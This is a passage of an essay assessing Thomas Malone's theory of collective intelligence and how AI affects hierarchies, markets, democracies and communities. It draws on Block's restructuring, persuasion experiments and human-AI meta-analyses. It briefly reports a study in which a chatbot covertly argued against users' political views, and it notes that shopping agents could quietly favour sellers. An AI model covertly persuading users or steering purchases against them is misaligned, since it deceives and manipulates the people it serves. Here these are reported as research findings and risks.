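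They think markets do badly on both counts. A tomato grower can learn from a higher price that fertiliser is scarce, but prices can't convey arguments about how to change farming. Markets also give rich people more say, which seems at odds with Malone's high rating for how evenly markets spread their benefits. Perhaps he rated them highly because both sides of a voluntary trade expect to gain, though one side can gain much more than the other.

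Farrell and Shalizi argue that hierarchies are good at sending orders down but bad at sending information up, because people hesitate to contradict their bosses. The people at the top also tend to have similar training, so they miss the same things.

Democracy makes people with different views argue, and Farrell and Shalizi don't expect them to be open-minded. They draw on the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who found that people reason poorly alone but much better in debates, where others test their arguments. A partisan who looks only for evidence for her own side can therefore still help the group. Farrell and Shalizi also defend political parties, because rival parties preserve different ideas for longer. In simulations by other researchers, problem solvers with few links to one another did better in the long run than fully connected ones, which quickly copied the first decent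 solution they saw.

The evidence from psychology is strongest for people who disagree but, in Mercier and Sperber's words, "have a common interest in the truth". A miner and a farmer whose crops are failing may not share that interest when they argue about closing a coal mine. Farrell and Shalizi accept that interests clash and that real democracies fall well short of equal power. They still expect democracies to solve problems better as power becomes more equal. This is plausible, but they don't directly compare democracies with markets and hierarchies on the same problem.

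Farrell and Shalizi's evidence also supports open argument more than it supports voting. Malone defines a democracy by its voting, but people can argue in any of his five types of supermind. In a hierarchy, for example, a chief executive can hear a fierce debate and then decide alone. Some of Farrell and Shalizi's examples of people thinking well together, such as Wikipedia and open-source software, are closer to Malone's communities than to his democracies.

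Malone's framework can also include the time people spend arguing over a decision. Suppose a firm's 1,000 employees would each spend two hours studying a question and voting on it, while a manager and her staff could settle it in a total of 40 hours. The vote takes 1,960 more hours. That extra time may be worth spending on whether to close a factory, if the employees know things the manager doesn't, but not on which printer to buy.

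The same reasoning supports dividing a large problem among several kinds of supermind. To cut carbon emissions, for example, elected legislators can debate the total limit, a government agency can enforce it, and companies can trade permits to decide which factories cut the most. This lets the public argue about the total limit without having to vote on each factory's emissions.

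## How does Malone expect computers and AI to change the balance, and what has happened?

Computers make it easier to send messages, count votes and compare offers. According to Principus, Malone expects this to help all five types of supermind, especially those in which making decisions takes the most effort. He therefore thinks democracies and markets will probably gain more than the others. He also expects groups to grow because of hyperconnectivity, his term for linking people to one another and to computers on a much larger scale than before.

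Suppose a town has 1,000 adults and 100 issues to settle. If everyone spends 10 minutes on each issue, voting takes about 16,700 hours. One official who spends 10 hours on each issue needs 1,000 hours. If computers cut the time each method takes to a tenth, the voters save about 15,000 hours and the official saves 900.

The official still costs less, by the same ratio as before, so cost alone gives the town no reason to switch. But the difference is now small enough that a modest benefit can outweigh it. Say an hour is worth $30 and voting produces decisions worth $100,000 more to the town. Voting is now worthwhile because its extra cost has fallen from $470,000 to $47,000.

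The time saved depends heavily on which part of the process gets faster. If voters spend nine of the ten minutes reading and thinking, instant voting by phone saves only a tenth of the time, and the town still spends 15,000 hours. AI could shorten the reading by summarising each issue, but voters would then depend on the summaries being fair.

Malone expects markets to be the other big winner, which is odd because he rates their decision costs as medium, much like those of hierarchies and communities. His 1986 model of coordination gives a better reason for this. In a decentralised market, the number of messages per job grows with the number of sellers, so cheaper messages help markets most in large groups.

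### The 1987 forecast

Malone made the case for markets before the web existed. *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1986), a summary of an article published in full the next year, compares a firm that makes a product itself with one that buys it. An outside supplier can usually make the product more cheaply because it serves many buyers. But coordination costs more, because the buyer has to compare suppliers and guard against dishonest ones.

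For example, a part might cost $100 to make in-house plus $10 to coordinate, or $90 to buy on the market plus $30 to coordinate. Making it is cheaper, at $110 against $120. If computers cut coordination costs by three quarters, making it costs $102.50 and buying it costs $97.50. Buying benefits more because it had the higher coordination costs. Malone and his co-authors therefore forecast that markets would coordinate a growing share of economic activity. They expected hierarchies to last where products are complex to describe and made for a particular customer.

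Their best early example was air travel. After airlines introduced computerised reservation systems, the share of bookings made through travel agents, who could compare airlines, rose from 35% to 70%.

The Economist's *Why collaborative thinking beats individual smarts*, an introduction to an interview with Malone, says that evidence for the forecast is "now everywhere". The statistical evidence is more mixed. In *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), Malone, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues tested the related idea that firms should shrink if they buy more and make less. They used data on information technology in American industries and four measures of firm size, including employees and sales per firm. They found that average firm size fell after an industry invested in the technology, with the largest fall two to three years later.

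Brynjolfsson later found the opposite pattern in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, written with Jin and Wang, which used more detailed data from US Census Bureau records of individual firms. Firms that used information technology more intensively grew larger, and large firms took a bigger share of their industries. Further statistical tests suggested that the technology probably caused the growth, which was stronger in sales than in employment.

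Firm size is only a rough test of the original forecast, though. A firm can shrink because it buys more from outside or because machines have replaced its workers, and a growing firm can also buy more from outside. Still, given the later study, it is hard to treat smaller firms as the normal result of better computers.

### Looser hierarchies

Malone also expects AI to change hierarchies from within. In a 2019 essay for the Wall Street Journal, he argued that companies need layers of managers mainly to make sure that many people doing routine work follow the same rules. Once machines do that work, the remaining staff design products, fix breakdowns and deal with surprises, and they often know better than their managers what to do. He expected many of them to work in adhocracies, which are loose organisations of shifting project teams. The futurist Alvin Toffler, who popularised the word,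 had made a similar prediction in 1970.

Malone allowed for exceptions, such as a high-end clothing chain that automates checkout and delivery but keeps its salespeople, whose work is skilled but fairly similar from shop to shop. An ordinary hierarchy could still manage them, and might even become more centralised by using cameras and AI to watch, rate and coach them. He thought flexible structures would be more common, but a few examples of each aren't enough to check that.

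The payments company Block is trying something more radical. It laid off about 4,000 people, or 40% of its staff, in February 2026, according to *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026). In March, Block's chief executive Jack Dorsey and Sequoia investor Roelof Botha set out their plan in an essay, *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*.

They argue that middle managers mainly pass information up and down. Because one person can manage only about three to eight others, a large organisation needs many layers, and each layer slows the flow of information. Block's staff work remotely, so most of their decisions, plans and code already exist as digital records. An AI system would use these records to keep a current picture of the whole company, and employees could consult it instead of waiting for a manager.

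Block would then need only three roles. Specialists would build and run the systems. Others would each be responsible for a problem, perhaps for 90 days, and could call on staff from several teams to solve it. "Player-coaches" would do technical work while helping colleagues develop.

This looks a lot like an adhocracy, but Malone expected AI to take over the work that needed managing, while Dorsey and Botha want it to take over much of the managing. Block would still be a hierarchy by Malone's definition, because the owner of a problem has authority over other people's time and Dorsey dismissed 40% of the staff without needing a vote.

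So far the results don't show whether the new structure works. Adams (2026) reported in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* that Dorsey said in August that Block was developing and releasing products faster with a little over half its former staff. But Block's gross profit grew 22% from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 24% just before the layoffs.

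Adjusted operating income rose much faster, by 92% to $923 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes this almost entirely to lending through Cash App, Block's payment app. The layoffs probably helped too. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* reports that Block expects them to save $800 million to $900 million a year. That is at least $200 million a quarter, and income rose by about $440 million. But cutting staff saves wages however the remaining people are organised. Block began more layoffs in November, although Dorsey had warned in February that repeated rounds destroy trust. He and Botha had also written that parts of the plan would probably break before they worked.

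### Votes by proxy

For democracies, Malone suggested "liquid democracy" to Asian Management Insights, in which people vote directly on the issues they care about and delegate their other votes to a person or a computer program. If each adult in the town votes on 10 issues and delegates the other 90, direct voting takes about 1,670 hours. This saves as much time as before without anyone having to read faster, though the delegates' time would add to the total.

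Delegating to a program creates a new problem if many people choose the same one. The 101 independent voters in the earlier Condorcet example were each right 60% of the time, but their majority was right about 98% of the time. If they all delegate to one program that is right 90% of the time, the town is right only 90% of the time, because it no longer has independent judgments to combine.

AI can also influence the votes that people cast themselves. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy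 whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

Covert nudging therefore looks like a smaller danger to elections than cheap, open persuasion on a huge scale. Open persuasion could also make voters wiser if the arguments are good, but a change of opinion doesn't show whether the arguments were good. These experiments are relevant to Malone's condition that voters be well informed, but they don't test liquid democracy.

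### Agents that shop

Computers have traded in financial markets for decades. In an experiment that Principus describes, markets with both people and bots worked better than markets with only people or only bots.

More recently, software has begun to buy things for ordinary people. In 1986, Malone, Yates and Benjamin imagined "automated buyers' agents" that would choose a flight by the traveller's rules about price, departure times, stops and seats. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to customers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web and make purchases through accounts that the user connects (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*). Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart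 of AI strategy*).

Agents like these should greatly reduce the effort of using a market. Hiring one of ten engineers took 22 messages in the decentralised market in Malone's 1986 model, but an agent could ask all ten for bids while the manager did other work.

This still isn't much evidence for the 1987 forecast, because someone who lets an agent book a flight was already buying flights in a market. Confirming the forecast would require evidence that firms have started buying goods and services they used to produce themselves, and counting users' accounts can't provide that.

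An agent can also serve the seller. The first airline reservation system, from United, let travel agents book only United flights. American's system included every airline but listed American first. Rival airlines and the regulator eventually forced both companies to remove the bias, and Malone and his co-authors expected the same in other industries. Bias might be harder to spot with a personal agent, because the user may see only the flight the agent chose.

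### Volunteers and rivals

Malone gives Wikipedia as a hopeful example for communities, since people and bots edit the same articles with very good results. He worries more about news feeds that companies tune for advertising revenue. According to Principus, he also considers software that would calculate a public reputation for everyone in a group from detailed records of what they do. This could let a large community of strangers rely on reputations, as a small team does, but it would require recording far more about each person.

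AI has already ended at least one online community. Some hobbyists rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. By October 2026 they were using AI to do it. That month the site decomp.dev announced that it was closing and said AI had broken the community side of the work (404 Media, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...*).

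Malone's argument about the falling cost of group decisions applies only if people still need a group. When AI lets one person do the work of a team, there may be nothing left for the group to decide. This is especially likely in a project to rebuild a game, because a computer can check the result against the original. Wikipedia's editors can't check an article about a disputed war this way, so they still need to reach agreement.

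For ecosystems, Malone expects new technology to make competition among superminds fiercer and faster. He told Asian Management Insights that the rapid spread of innovations was probably a good effect and that killer robots in wars were probably a bad one. No standard measure compares how many decisions are settled by power with how many are settled by votes, prices or authority, so it isn't possible to say whether the share settled by ecosystems has grown. But technology could also help ecosystems by making force a less risky way to settle disputes, for example if autonomous weapons let a country attack without endangering its soldiers.

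### Are people and computers better together?

Malone is optimistic because he thinks people and computers can act more intelligently together than either can alone. His own research shows that they often don't. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

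They compared results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 but did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the same researchers tested the detection of fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI's advice.

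The type of task mattered too. Combinations did worse than the better partner by 0.27 when choosing among fixed options. They did better by 0.19 when creating something, though that gain could be due to chance.

The same team found a similar pattern for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, although this could reflect other differences among the experiments.

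Some of the failures may come from how researchers set up the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that in most of them, researchers didn't tell participants whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, it is hard for people to learn when to trust the AI. Experiments that gave both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice tended to show gains from combining people and AI, but only new experiments can show whether the feedback caused those gains.

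In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi, Lifshitz and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, participants developed ideas for their own business units. About half had access to GPT-4, or to GPT-4o in the July workshop. Expert judges then scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

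| Group | Gain in quality over one person without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 |

On average, one person with AI did about as well as a pair with or without it. But about 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 6% of those from people working alone without AI.

AI helped people create ideas but not choose among them. Everyone wrote five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. The people with AI still ended up with better proposals because their ideas were better to begin with. Malone's five kinds of supermind differ in how they decide, and AI didn't help with deciding here.

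The experiment had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the people added anything to what the AI would have produced alone. This limitation matters more as models improve. The earlier results suggest that if AI outperforms people on more tasks, letting people make the final decision will lower performance more often.

Neither the 2024 analysis nor the field experiment compares the five types of supermind, so the results can't show whether democracies and markets gain more from AI than hierarchies do. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person took advice from an AI and then made the final decision. In the field experiment at Procter & Gamble, one person decided or two people agreed. Neither study compared these arrangements with voting or trading on the same task.

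### Who sets the goals?

Malone told Asian Management Insights that however much computers can do, "we will probably still want humans" to set their goals and to judge the results by human values. He said people would often manage computers.

His own 2026 study illustrates this arrangement. Malone and his co-authors chose the question and wrote the rules for which papers to include. AI agents then screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages. They also had a model from a different company check 30 at each stage, so AI did part of the judging.

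As AI agents become more capable, there is less reason to have people check their answers. A person who is worse than the AI at spotting fake reviews will also be worse at spotting its mistakes. But greater capability doesn't weaken the case for letting people choose the goals in the same way. An agent might predict exactly how many jobs and how much pollution a new factory would bring, but the town would still have to decide how much pollution to accept in exchange for the jobs.

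Even so, people could give up this role gradually without deciding to. Dorsey and Botha would leave ethical and high-stakes decisions at Block to people. But they want the AI system to put together financial products for individual customers, such as a loan for a restaurant before a slow season, without a product manager deciding to offer them. When the system can't build what a customer seems to need, whatever was missing would go on Block's list of things to develop next. Employees would still do much of the building, but the system would choose many of their goals.
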